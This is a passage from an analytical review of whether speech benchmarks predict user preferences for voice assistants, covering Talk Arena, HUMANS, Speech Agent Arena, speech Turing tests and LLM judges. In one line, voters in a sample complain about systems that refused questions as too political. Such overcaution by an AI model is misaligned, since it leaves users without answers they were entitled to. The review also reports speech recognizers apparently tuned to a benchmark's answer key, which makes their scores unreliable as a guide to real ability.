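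The strongest correlation in the table is negative (ρ = −0.89). A random ordering of six systems gives a ρ at least this far from zero about one time in 30. With 20 benchmarks, one such value is not surprising, so it is weak evidence that users dislike systems that are good at picking out names.

### Combining benchmarks in a regression

Several benchmarks together might predict votes better than any one of them. Li and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on the votes, leaving out ties. For each benchmark, they calculated the difference between systems A and B as

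d = (s_B − s_A) / (|s_A| + |s_B|)

where s is a system's score. LMSYS's style control uses the same kind of proportional difference for answer length. It puts error rates and percentages on a common scale, but it also magnifies small differences between low scores. On questions, GPT-4o's 65.2 against the pipeline's 56.5 gives a difference of 0.07. On age, Qwen2-Audio's 12.3 against Typhoon's 5.0 gives 0.42, although the gap in points is smaller and both systems did worse than guessing.

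Many benchmarks rose and fell together across the systems, so a regression couldn't separate their effects. Li and colleagues dropped 14 of them and merged the two transcription tests, which left five predictors. In outline, the model is

log-odds that the user prefers B = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₅d₅ + (u_B − u_A)

The β values are fixed effects, one per benchmark, that measure how strongly a lead on that benchmark goes with winning votes. The u values are random effects, one per system, that the procedure treats as draws from a bell curve centered on zero. They account for whatever makes a system popular apart from its benchmark scores, such as its writing style.

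Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks explain only 30% of the variance in preferences, based on a marginal R² of 0.30, which includes only the variance explained by the benchmarks. The conditional R², which also includes the variance explained by the system terms, was 0.99.

The two R² values more likely describe differences in the systems' overall popularity than individual votes. The systems' ratings lie roughly between 0.4 and 1.4 on a scale where a system rated a beats one rated b with probability a/(a + b), so even the most popular system would beat the least popular one only about 78% of the time. No predictor could explain 99% of the variance in votes this uncertain.

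Even then, the data provide little basis for separating the effects of the benchmarks from those of the systems. Six ratings have only five independent gaps between them, and with suitable weights, five benchmarks can reproduce almost any five gaps. The benchmark terms and the system terms can therefore explain the same votes. When Li and colleagues removed the system terms, the effect of transcription turned positive.

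Two benchmarks had significant positive effects. One was Public-SG-Speech (β = 0.167), a test of spoken questions that a system can answer from a transcript alone. The other was age prediction (β = 0.314), on which every system scored below chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the age test reflects systematic biases in the systems rather than real skill. The effect could also be an accident of which six systems they compared. In either case, it isn't good evidence that improving a model's age prediction would make users prefer it.

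### Why the pipeline came first

Most participants asked questions they could just as well have typed. Li and colleagues listened to 100 randomly chosen recordings and sorted them by topic.

| Type of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50% | What a galaxy is |
| Advice | 17% | What to know before buying brine shrimp |
| Chat | 16% | Good morning, how are you? |
| Carrying out a task | 10% | Summarize a novel |
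| Other | 7% | – |

Knowledge, advice and task requests made up 77% of the total, and for these, speech was mainly a quick way to enter words. A transcript contains nearly everything a system needs to answer them, so a pipeline loses little by discarding the sound. Yet 12 of the 20 benchmarks test whether a model can tell who the speaker is or what the speaker feels or intends. In a summary for general readers, Li and colleagues call for benchmarks of practical voice tasks instead.

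Voters' reasons also had more to do with the answers than with how well the models understood speech. In a random sample of 100 explanations, 31% mentioned the level of detail and 24% helpfulness, including complaints about systems that refused a question as too political. Another 12% mentioned the language of the answer, 11% its accuracy, and 11% how human it seemed. Voters disagreed about whether seeming human was good. Some liked a friendly, inquisitive model, while one praised an AI for admitting that it can't have opinions.

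The interest in detail suggests longer answers had an advantage, as they do in Chatbot Arena, and Talk Arena's ratings do not correct for length or formatting. Newer votes show how much correcting for them might matter. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena run by the company Scale AI, where people vote during their everyday conversations with voice models. One of its two rankings also covers spoken requests with written answers. Voters there favored longer answers and, even more strongly, rich formatting.

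Correcting for both raised GPT Realtime by 51 rating points and lowered Gemini 3 Pro by 29. But the order of the eight models hardly changed, apart from a swap between two that were nearly tied. A style correction might therefore narrow the gaps in Talk Arena but leave the pipeline in first place. The new ranking includes no pipeline, so it can't show whether one would still rank first.

Other experiments support the idea that a good text model matters more than direct access to the sound when the words are enough. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared audio models with pipelines on identifying the topics of news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering common-sense questions, all read aloud by synthetic voices. Some pipelines used the same text model as the audio model, so a better text model couldn't explain any difference in their results. When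 the audio model Ultravox and its matching pipeline both got a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the text model.

Noise also affected pipelines less. When background babble was as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about 10 points on film reviews, while Billa's strongest pipeline lost fewer than 3. This could have helped pipelines a little in Talk Arena, where 7% of the sampled recordings had background noise such as music or other voices.

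The pipeline's low benchmark scores in Talk Arena are partly due to the choice of tests and of text model. *AHELM* (2025) compared 14 audio models with three pipelines on a different set of static tests. The best pipeline, which used GPT-4o to answer, beat nine of the audio models. Its speech recognizer was more accurate and more robust to noise than most of the audio models. The pipelines did poorly on music and other non-speech sounds.

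Pipelines can also do well when the answers are spoken. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had people talk to voice assistants for ten minutes and rate them out of six. A pipeline built on GPT-4o mini averaged 4.51, while the version of GPT-4o mini that takes in and produces sound directly averaged 3.69. In the same study, speech benchmarks correlated with satisfaction at 0.85.

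But pipelines are not always ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks 21 systems by blind votes after live spoken conversations about tasks such as booking a dental appointment. Its three pipelines rank 5th, 12th and 19th. They use fairly small and old text models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a pipeline with a better text model might rank higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the preferred systems in the conversations it reviewed tended to reply quickly and sound natural. Neither quality mattered in Talk Arena, where people read the answers.

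### How much six systems can establish

With six systems, the approximate 95% interval for ρ = 0.49 runs from −0.53 to 0.93, and the 7,500 votes don't narrow it. The study is therefore compatible with a benchmark that predicts users' preferences about as well as the best text benchmarks do, and also with one that tends to rank systems in the opposite order from users.

All 20 benchmarks stayed at or below 0.49, but this strengthens the case less than 20 independent results would, because the benchmarks' scores were closely related. Li and colleagues found that five underlying patterns account for 95% of the variance in the scores. A random ordering of six systems has a ρ above 0.49 about 15% of the time. The chance that no benchmark would exceed 0.49 is therefore about 4% for 20 independent, useless benchmarks, but about 45% if the 20 amounted to only five independent ones.

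Li and colleagues' choice of systems probably also lowered the correlations. To save money, they kept the six that most often ranked in the top five on the static tests. This restricted the range of benchmark scores by removing the systems that any reasonable test would have placed at the bottom.

Two of the excluded models, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, scored 25.7 and 6.4 on instruction following, far below the other six. If users had ranked them seventh and eighth, the correlation for instruction following would have risen from −0.49 to 0.38, and the one for question answering from −0.09 to 0.55. So the benchmarks might have been useful for rejecting bad systems even though they couldn't rank the good ones.

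The contrast with text is therefore less stark than Li and colleagues suggest. AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 came from 38 models of widely varying quality, while the speech figures came from six preselected systems. A fairer comparison is with small groups of strong text models, for which MMLU's correlation with Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.46 to 0.85. The speech correlations were still lower than most of those, but six systems are too few to tell how much worse speech benchmarks predict user preference in general.

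### Single questions and written answers

Each vote in Talk Arena followed one request and one reply. Li and colleagues think this short format probably lowered the ranks of GPT-4o and Gemini, which were designed for long-term use. In Voice Showdown, more than half of the votes came after the first turn. Li and colleagues also expect people to ask for different things once they know what a voice system can do and feel comfortable speaking to it. Voice Showdown's requests fit that expectation, as 40% were chitchat and 33% were open questions, compared with 16% chat and 50% knowledge questions in Talk Arena, although the categories don't match exactly.

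All the participants lived in the United States, so the votes mostly concern English. This put the multilingual open models at a disadvantage. Typhoon sometimes answered English speakers in Thai, and Qwen2-Audio sometimes answered in Chinese. Users had good reason to reject an answer they couldn't read, but such votes don't show how well the system understood the question. Leaving out Typhoon alone raises the correlation for instruction following from −0.49 to −0.10. In 2026, Gosai and colleagues found that GPT Realtime 1.5 still answered about 20% of non-English requests in English when it replied aloud.

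Showing the answers as text may be the study's most serious limitation, since people who speak to a system often want to hear the reply. GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that its developers had tuned to speak its answers. A short, conversational reply may sound right aloud but seem too brief on the page beside Llama's written one, so Li and colleagues think GPT-4o probably lost votes because of the format.

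People seem to judge the same words differently when they hear them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), one group read 100 pairs of chatbot answers and another listened to them in a synthetic voice. Based on average ratings from about nine people per answer, the two groups preferred the same answer in only 53 pairs, hardly more than chance. Many pairs were close, and agreement was higher when one answer was clearly ahead, so some of the disagreement is noise. Length also raised listeners' ratings less than readers'. If detailed answers helped the pipeline in Talk Arena, they might have helped less had the participants listened to them.

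## Ratings after full spoken conversations

In Talk Arena, people voted after making a single request and reading the answers. Gan and colleagues tested whether static benchmark scores predict satisfaction when people hold a whole conversation and hear the replies. They recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States, randomly assigned each person one voice assistant and one scenario, and let them talk for ten minutes.

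A fifth of the participants simply chatted. Two fifths had a goal adapted from real chatbot conversations, such as planning a week of meals and workouts to lose weight. The others asked the assistant to do something in a simulated app, such as posting about a food festival and liking other people's posts. Afterward, participants rated the conversation from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction, understanding, naturalness, response quality and effectiveness at the task.

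The static score came from 40 tasks in five existing collections, with about 16,000 items. The tasks range from transcription and emotion recognition to trivia questions and refusing harmful requests. Gan and colleagues converted every task's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the plain average.

| System | Satisfaction | Static average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 |
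| GPT-4o mini pipeline | 4.51 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.85, compared with 0.49 for the best single benchmark in Talk Arena. The static average ranks 17 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order as users. Its largest error is for the pipeline, which ranks fifth on the tests and third with users.

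With only seven systems, however, the estimated correlation is imprecise, and the usual approximate confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.98. The estimate also depends heavily on Ultravox, which is last in both columns. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.72 and the interval includes zero. Gan and colleagues don't report these figures, which are calculated here from their published averages.

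The choice of voices may have raised the correlation too. Five of the seven systems produce only text, so Gan and colleagues had the same speech synthesizer read those systems' answers aloud, in order to compare the underlying models fairly. This removed much of the variation in voice that people would hear among commercial products. Most of the 40 tasks don't measure voice quality, so the full set would probably predict satisfaction less well if each system had its own voice.

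### Learning weights from seven systems

Running the 40 tasks on 18 systems took about 1,520 hours of GPU time and $2,400 in fees, so Gan and colleagues looked for a smaller set of items that would give the same result. Their best method for sets of 50 or more groups items that are similar in sound, wording and how the systems scored on them, then keeps one from each group. Scores on 50 items chosen this way had a correlation of 0.93 with the full average, and 200 items predicted satisfaction as well as the full set.

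They then tried to improve the prediction by giving each item its own weight, using ridge regression. This method chooses a constant b and weights w₁ to wₙ that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (rating − b − w₁s₁ − … − wₙsₙ)² + α × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The s values are a system's scores on the n items, and the sum runs over the systems used for training. The second part penalizes large weights, because six ratings can't determine 100 weights on their own. With 100 selected items, the weighted score correlated with satisfaction at 0.98.

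The 0.98 is much less impressive than it looks. In each round, Gan and colleagues trained the weights on six systems and left out the seventh, but they calculated the correlation over all seven. Six of the seven predictions were therefore for systems whose ratings had been used in training. On the published ratings, a formula that returned those six ratings unchanged and used their average for the seventh would get an average correlation of about 0.91 by this method, without using any test scores. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure inflates the values and say that they can't be compared directly with the unweighted correlations, although the paper's abstract compares the 0.98 with the unweighted 0.85.

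In a fairer check, described in an appendix, Gan and colleagues trained the weights on five systems, predicted which of the other two had the higher user rating, and repeated this for all 21 pairs.

| Items | Correct pairs, unweighted | Correct pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 selected | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| 100 selected | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| All 15,964 | 81.0% | 85.7% |

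With all the items, weighting raises the number of correctly predicted pairs from 17 to 18. The gain is also about one pair with the 100 selected items, and weighting makes the prediction worse with random items. This is very little evidence that the learned weights would work on new systems. Gutierrez and colleagues needed around 1,000 models to learn weights for text benchmarks, so it would be surprising if seven models were enough for speech.

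### Complaints about the voice, satisfaction with the help

Of the 741 participants who left comments explaining their ratings, 621 complained or suggested an improvement. GPT-5.2 drew up 25 categories of complaint and sorted the comments into them, placing a comment in more than one category where needed. These are eight of the categories.

| Complaint | Share of the 621 comments |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
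| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow replies | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too much detail | 17.2% |
| Misunderstanding what the user wanted | 13.2% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |
| Incorrect information | 4.7% |

Of the comments, 56.7% mention at least one of three faults of conversational style, which are robotic speech, stilted conversation and too much detail. The paper also gives a figure of 78.9%, but this counts some comments more than once. Gan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks focus on correctness while users care about the experience of the conversation.

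People complained most about how the assistant sounded, but the ratings suggest that their satisfaction depended more on whether it helped. Across the 776 conversations, overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.78 with task effectiveness and 0.77 with response quality, but only 0.63 with naturalness.

These findings are compatible, because a fault that nearly all systems share can annoy everyone without explaining why some conversations went better than others. Robotic speech came up in about 40% of the complaints about GPT-4o audio, the best-liked system, and 45% of those about Ultravox, the least liked. Many of the complaints were also mild. One participant gave naturalness four out of six because the voice was a little monotone. Similarly, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports that expressiveness and intelligibility best predicted which synthetic voices listeners preferred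 in Indian languages, and suggests that robustness mattered less because most of the systems were already robust.

The study's design probably made task success matter more than it would in everyday use. Participants earned an extra dollar for completing a goal-oriented task, and during the app tasks a panel showed them whether the assistant's actions had worked. Someone booking a real flight might not learn until later that the booking had failed.

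The correlations also describe individual conversations, so they don't show which quality would raise a system's rank. Across the seven systems' average ratings, satisfaction correlated almost equally with naturalness (0.97) and effectiveness (0.96).

The comments help explain why users preferred the GPT-4o mini pipeline to the version that generates speech directly. Inconsistent voice or language came up in 31% of complaints about the direct version, compared with 6% of complaints about the pipeline. Audio glitches came up in 19% and 8%, respectively.

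GPT-4o audio received the highest ratings even though it had the most complaints about delay. Gan and colleagues infer that people will wait for a better answer. But their software waited for two seconds of silence before ending the user's turn, so every system was slow to reply. Differences in speed may have mattered less than they would in a faster setup.

### Votes and task success in a public arena

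For the app tasks, Gan and colleagues also measured the share of required steps each system completed. Across the seven systems, this share correlated with satisfaction at 0.87. In Artificial Analysis' larger public arena, success is much more weakly related to preference.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), the voters are paid participants who try two systems on one of 35 scenarios. Fifteen scenarios require an action, such as ordering takeout. The system succeeds only if it sends the correct final command to the software that places the order.

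On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, voters gave the highest rating, 1046, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting, which had a success rate of 74.6%. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest success rate, 94.7%, but ranked ninth with a rating of 908. The gap in ratings means voters would prefer the Gemini system in about 69% of comparisons. Across all 21 systems, the correlation between published ratings and success rates is 0.28, with an approximate interval from −0.17 to 0.64. The correlation falls to about 0.19 without one Qwen system that succeeded 29% of the time.

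One likely reason is that callers can't always tell whether the system did what they asked. Artificial Analysis found that some conversations sounded successful although the final command failed. The votes also cover 20 scenarios that require no action, which weakens the link. In addition, most of the arena's systems succeed fairly often, while those in the HUMANS study completed between 30% and 68% of the steps.

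Response speed seems to matter more in this arena than it did to Gan and colleagues' participants. The top-rated system began speaking after 0.96 seconds on average, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, in last place, took 1.54 seconds. Faster systems generally got higher ratings, though they may also have been better in other ways.

Reasoning scores are more like scores on text benchmarks such as MMLU. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives results on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, for four of the systems in the arena.

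| System and reasoning setting | Big Bench Audio | Arena rating | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 97.1% | 839 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 1014 | 2 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 914 | 7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% | 881 | 13 |

The test is too easy to separate the first three systems, which score within half a point of each other, but the ratings imply that voters would prefer Gemini to Grok in about 73% of comparisons. The last two rows are more informative because they show the same model with more and less time to reason. The high setting scores 25 points higher on the test, but its rating is only 33 points higher, which is within the margin of error. Booking a dental appointment probably doesn't require much reasoning, so the extra time might help more with harder requests.

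Gosai and colleagues report that in Voice Showdown, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash lead when answers are written, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio leads when they are spoken. A benchmark that predicted one ranking well could therefore predict the other poorly, although the two rankings may not include the same models.

### Passing as human

Some researchers have tested whether a system sounds human rather than whether users are satisfied with it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine speech systems in *Human or Machine?*. Volunteers recorded short conversations with each system on everyday topics. In one, the system played a mother whose child had scored only 60 on a math exam. 397 people then listened to these recordings, mixed with real human conversations and synthetic ones, and judged whether the second speaker was human.

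No system passed. In 2,968 judgments, listeners thought the systems were human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese.

Li, Gao and colleagues also compared the pass rates with reasoning accuracy on MMAU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds. The correlation was 0.05, which they interpret as evidence that reasoning ability and human-likeness are nearly unrelated. But only four systems had both scores, and the approximate interval runs from −0.96 to 0.96, so the true correlation could be almost anything.

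The ratings of the recordings are better evidence. Annotators scored each conversation on 18 features, and experts reviewed the scores. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and remembering what the other speaker had said. They did much worse on rhythm, intonation and emotion, and agreed, thanked and apologized too much. Reasoning tests would not detect most of these faults.

### Sounding human and being good to talk to

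Even a perfect measure of human-likeness might not predict which voice people want to talk to. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues tested this in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), using 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service agents. Six commercial speech synthesizers, with eight voices each, spoke the same words. Listeners heard what the customer had just said, then two versions of the reply. Half the listeners judged which version sounded more like a real person, and the other half judged which agent they would rather talk to.

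The table gives each synthesizer's estimated chance of winning against an average one, for the four whose ranks changed.

| Synthesizer | Sounds more human | Would rather talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. OpenAI's synthesizer came last on both questions.

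A second experiment compared the synthesizers with the actors. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in only 19% of comparisons, but they preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred Cartesia, the most popular synthesizer, about as often as they preferred the actors.

The choice of voice also mattered, as differences among one synthesizer's voices were about three-quarters as large as differences between synthesizers. Many studies test each system with only one voice, so their rankings may reflect the voices as much as the systems.

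Girard and colleagues then tested three programs that predict how natural a recording will sound to listeners: UTMOS, its successor UTMOSv2, and NISQA. None of them predicted which agent listeners would rather talk to. Listeners were less likely to pick recordings with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores as the more human ones, and all three programs scored the actors below every synthesizer.

This matters for the HUMANS benchmark because five of its 40 tasks are UTMOS scores, so an eighth of its static average may measure something users don't value. However, the customer-service experiment covers only short replies from modern commercial synthesizers, so UTMOS could still be useful for detecting a really bad voice.

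Simpler measurements of the recordings did better. On both questions, listeners tended to favor faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. More variation in pitch made them more willing to talk to an agent, but had less effect on how human the agent sounded.

### Language models as judges of speech

Language models that accept audio can also act as judges, as GPT-4 Turbo does for AlpacaEval. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such judges with human raters. It tested the judges only on synthesized speech, not on conversations. The researchers work at Hume AI, which develops voice models.

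The judges agreed with people most when there was a known answer to check, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly. They did poorly at judging sound quality, whether a voice suited its role, and whether it still sounded like the same speaker after being told to sound furious.

The judges' apparent skill at rating expression also came largely from easy cases. Their average correlation with human ratings was 0.47 across all the tests of expression, but only 0.25 without the tests in which the words or an explicit instruction made the intended emotion obvious. Ayllon and colleagues recommend using the judges for screening and checking correctness, and using people to rate everything that depends on how speech sounds.

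Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings. Clips had as few as three raters each. Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings of spoken answers are only moderately reliable with three or four raters and need about nine to approach good reliability.

General-purpose models did even worse as judges in the speech Turing test. On average, nine of them correctly identified whether the speaker was human or machine 45% of the time, compared with 73% for people. Two-thirds of the test recordings had a synthetic speaker, so always answering "machine" would have scored 67%. The best of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. Li, Gao and colleagues trained a model for the task that was right 96% of the time, but detecting machines is different from predicting what users like.

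Training a judge directly on human preferences is more promising. The judge in *REAL* (2026) agreed with people on 84% of pairs of recordings in its standard test. It ranked four speech synthesizers in the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.96 between the win rates, but it underestimated one synthesizer's win rate by 15 percentage points and overestimated another's by 13. The correlation is also weak evidence that the judge would rank new synthesizers correctly, because it is based on only four.

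Tests with a fixed answer key avoid the problems of using a judge, but developers can train on them. Ayllon and colleagues muted names and numbers in recordings from a public transcription benchmark, and some speech recognizers still output the missing words. Some also reproduced mistakes from the benchmark's transcripts instead of what the speaker had said. Most of the 11 recognizers showed at least one sign of tuning to the benchmark, so a better transcription score may not mean that a system understands its users better.

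## Why agreement in text need not carry over to speech

A static test can predict user preference even if its questions are unlike users' requests. Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, but if models that do well on MMLU also tend to write better answers, scores and votes will rise together. This requires some general ability that affects both. The weaker its effect, the more the test has to include the requests people make and measure the qualities they notice. In speech, general ability may have a weaker effect than in text, and tests may include fewer of the requests users make and measure fewer of the qualities they notice.

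### A general ability behind the scores

Researchers use principal component analysis to check whether many tests measure only a few abilities. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If eight tests have equal variance and every pair correlates at r, the first component accounts for (1 + 7r)/8 of the variance, which is 12.5% if the tests are uncorrelated and about 80% if r is 0.77.

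In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied this method to 77 text models and eight benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-C. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasized math and code, and the third emphasized mainly programming. Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so larger training runs tended to raise most scores together. Ruan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards.

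A strong general ability could explain why multiple-choice tests predict votes across a wide range of text models. Suppose test scores correlate with that ability at a, user ratings correlate with it at b, and the scores and ratings are otherwise unrelated. The scores then correlate with the ratings at a × b. If a and b are both 0.9, this correlation is 0.81. If b is only 0.5, it drops to 0.45, even though the test measures the ability as well as before. Principal components of test scores give no information about b, because they are calculated without user ratings.

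In Talk Arena, five principal components explained 95% of the variance in nine systems' scores on 20 speech benchmarks. Li and colleagues compare this to the result for text, where three components explained 97%. Both analyses could produce at most eight components, because the speech study tested only nine systems and the text study used eight tests. Random scores for nine systems on 20 tests would usually need six or seven components to reach 95%. The speech scores therefore seem to depend less on one general ability than the text scores do, though nine systems are too few to be sure.

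Even if a single component dominated the benchmark scores, that would not show that users care about it. Suppose a researcher collects ten tests of recognizing accent, age and gender, and one voice-analysis skill raises all ten scores. That skill would explain nearly all the variance, but it would be a poor predictor of how well a system explains what a galaxy is. A skill that accounts for only 10% of a score's variance could alone determine users' ratings, and the score would then correlate with those ratings at only √0.10, or 0.32.

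*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far a general ability extends across a larger set of speech systems. It tested 27 configurations of audio models on simulated customer-service calls in which the caller interrupts. An LLM judge decided whether each model's next reply advanced the task better than GPT-4o Audio's did, and whether the model recovered properly from the interruption, for example by accepting a correction and then returning to the right step. The published scores on these two measures have a Pearson correlation of 0.68 across all 27 configurations, but only about 0.1 across the 17 from OpenAI and Google.

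Most of the overall correlation between advancing the task and recovering from an interruption comes from the weakest open models, which do badly at both. Among the other systems, one skill predicts the other only weakly. The correlation drops partly because the 17 recovery scores fall in a narrow range, from 58% to 70%, and are noisy, with margins of error of about 4 points. Ayllon and colleagues also found uneven results across voice skills, and recommend reporting a profile of abilities instead of a single score.

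### What people ask for when they speak

Talk Arena's participants rarely asked about math or programming, which are common topics in typed chats. Li and colleagues suggest that symbols and exact formatting are hard to dictate. A benchmark of math or code could therefore predict votes on typed requests better than votes on spoken ones. Tests of accent and age recognition match spoken requests even less closely.

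However, half of the requests were knowledge questions. These resemble the questions in MMLU, and a system can answer them from a transcript. Text benchmarks might therefore predict users' preferences for spoken answers to these questions, if models do as well on spoken questions as on written ones.

In 2025, OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored far below its text model GPT-5 on the same questions, but most of the gap probably came from GPT-5's long reasoning before it answers and not from speech. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) converted 2,931 items from text benchmarks into speech. GPT-5 solved 74.8% of the competition math problems in text, while GPT-realtime solved 6.1% of them aloud. GPT-4o, an older text model that does not reason at length before it answers, solved only 10.4% in text. Averaged over five subjects, GPT-realtime was 40 points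 behind GPT-5 but only 5 behind GPT-4o.

Giving the same model the same questions as text and as speech is more informative. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) did this with questions whose answers are passages in a text. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Question as audio | Question as text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.588 | 0.589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.567 | 0.584 |
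| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.558 | 0.581 |
| GPT-4o | 0.555 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.484 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.477 | 0.561 |

Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with text and audio, while the two smallest models scored about 0.08 lower with audio. GPT-4o tied for first with text but came fourth with audio. Even if users cared only about correct answers, text scores would have ranked GPT-4o too high for speech.

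Other comparisons found that the loss from text to speech varies by model. All four models in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) scored lower on a spoken version of MMLU than in text. In Salimi and colleagues' interruption test, the open models did worse with audio than with text, but the commercial models showed no such gap.

Sometimes a single kind of problem accounts for most of the drop in score from text to speech. *Web of lies* is a logic puzzle about which people are telling the truth. According to *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), Phi-4 solved 91.6% of these puzzles in text but did no better than chance when it heard them. Without this task, Phi-4's average drop fell from 13.1 points to 3.9, and a Qwen model scored slightly higher with speech than with text.

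A gap between text and voice also appears when the system has to act on a request. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI the same 278 customer-service tasks that text agents do. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice systems completed 31% to 51% when the simulated caller spoke clearly with an American accent, and 26% to 38% when the calls had noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%, so a lack of reasoning could again explain much of the gap on clear calls.

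These figures are already out of date. *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it speaks, reached 67% in April 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis got 52.1% when it ran the benchmark on the same system. Neither source explains the 15-point difference, so the remaining gap between speech and text is uncertain.

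The speaker's accent can change which system does better. On retail tasks with American voices, xAI's original system completed 48% and Google's 45%. With varied accents and no other changes, xAI's fell to 30% and Google's to 44%. The accents were synthetic, so real speakers might get different results. Typed text has no accent, so a text benchmark can't measure how accents affect a system.

### Delay, interruptions and turn-taking

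In a spoken conversation, users notice how long a system takes to reply, whether it talks over them, and what it sounds like. A score for the text of an answer leaves all of this out, but newer benchmarks measure some of it. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, a benchmark for systems that can listen and speak at once. It tests whether a system waits when the user pauses, ignores an "mm-hm", replies when the user has finished, and responds to an interruption.

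*TurnBench* (2026) compares how well 14 systems detect when a speaker has finished or is interrupting. The best, a specialized turn-taking model called VAP, detected 84.5% of turn endings and 94.5% of interruptions, with median delays of 368 and 994 milliseconds respectively.

Ray and colleagues measured turn-taking during the customer-service calls with noise and accents.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
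|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 26% | 38% |
| Average delay in replying or stopping | 0.90 s | 1.14 s | 1.15 s |
| Responded when it should | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| Rate of interrupting the caller | 14% | 21% | 84% |
| Ignored sounds and remarks it should ignore | 6% | 54% | 57% |

xAI's system completed the most tasks but interrupted callers by far the most often. OpenAI's replied fastest, but it also reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hm" and remark meant for someone else. A ranking by task success alone would hide these differences. The data can't show which system people would prefer, because the callers were simulated and, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, more patient than real ones.

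A newer model can also be better at the task but worse at conversation. When a caller said "mm-hm" in the middle of a sentence, the Gemini 2.5 models that Salimi and colleagues tested carried on correctly 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 13% to 32% for the Gemini 3 models. With reasoning turned off, Gemini 3 Flash beat the baseline at advancing the task in 59.8% of comparisons, compared with 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

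How much these omissions lower a correlation depends on whether systems with good answers also deliver them well. Suppose ratings depend equally on content and delivery, both vary by the same amount across systems, and a test measures content perfectly. If content and delivery correlate at c, the test correlates with the ratings at

√((1 + c)/2)

This gives 0.87 if c is 0.5, 0.71 if content and delivery are unrelated, and 0.50 if c is −0.5.

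Reasoning could make c negative because it takes time. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o began its text answers after about one second, while GPT-5 began after 4.5 seconds at low reasoning effort and 36 seconds at high effort. A reader may accept a delay that would be awkward on a call. However, developers with strong models may also build faster and more natural voice systems, which would make c positive.

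A quality that users notice doesn't always change which system they prefer. In the HUMANS study, the best-liked system also drew the most complaints about delay. A text-based score becomes a less accurate predictor of preference only if systems differ in the qualities it omits and users care enough about those differences to change which system they prefer.

### Comparing the two speech studies

These are reasons to expect lower correlations in speech, but they don't establish that correlations are lower. The two main studies got very different results, but they also differ in almost every part of their design.

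| | Talk Arena | HUMANS |
|---|---|---|
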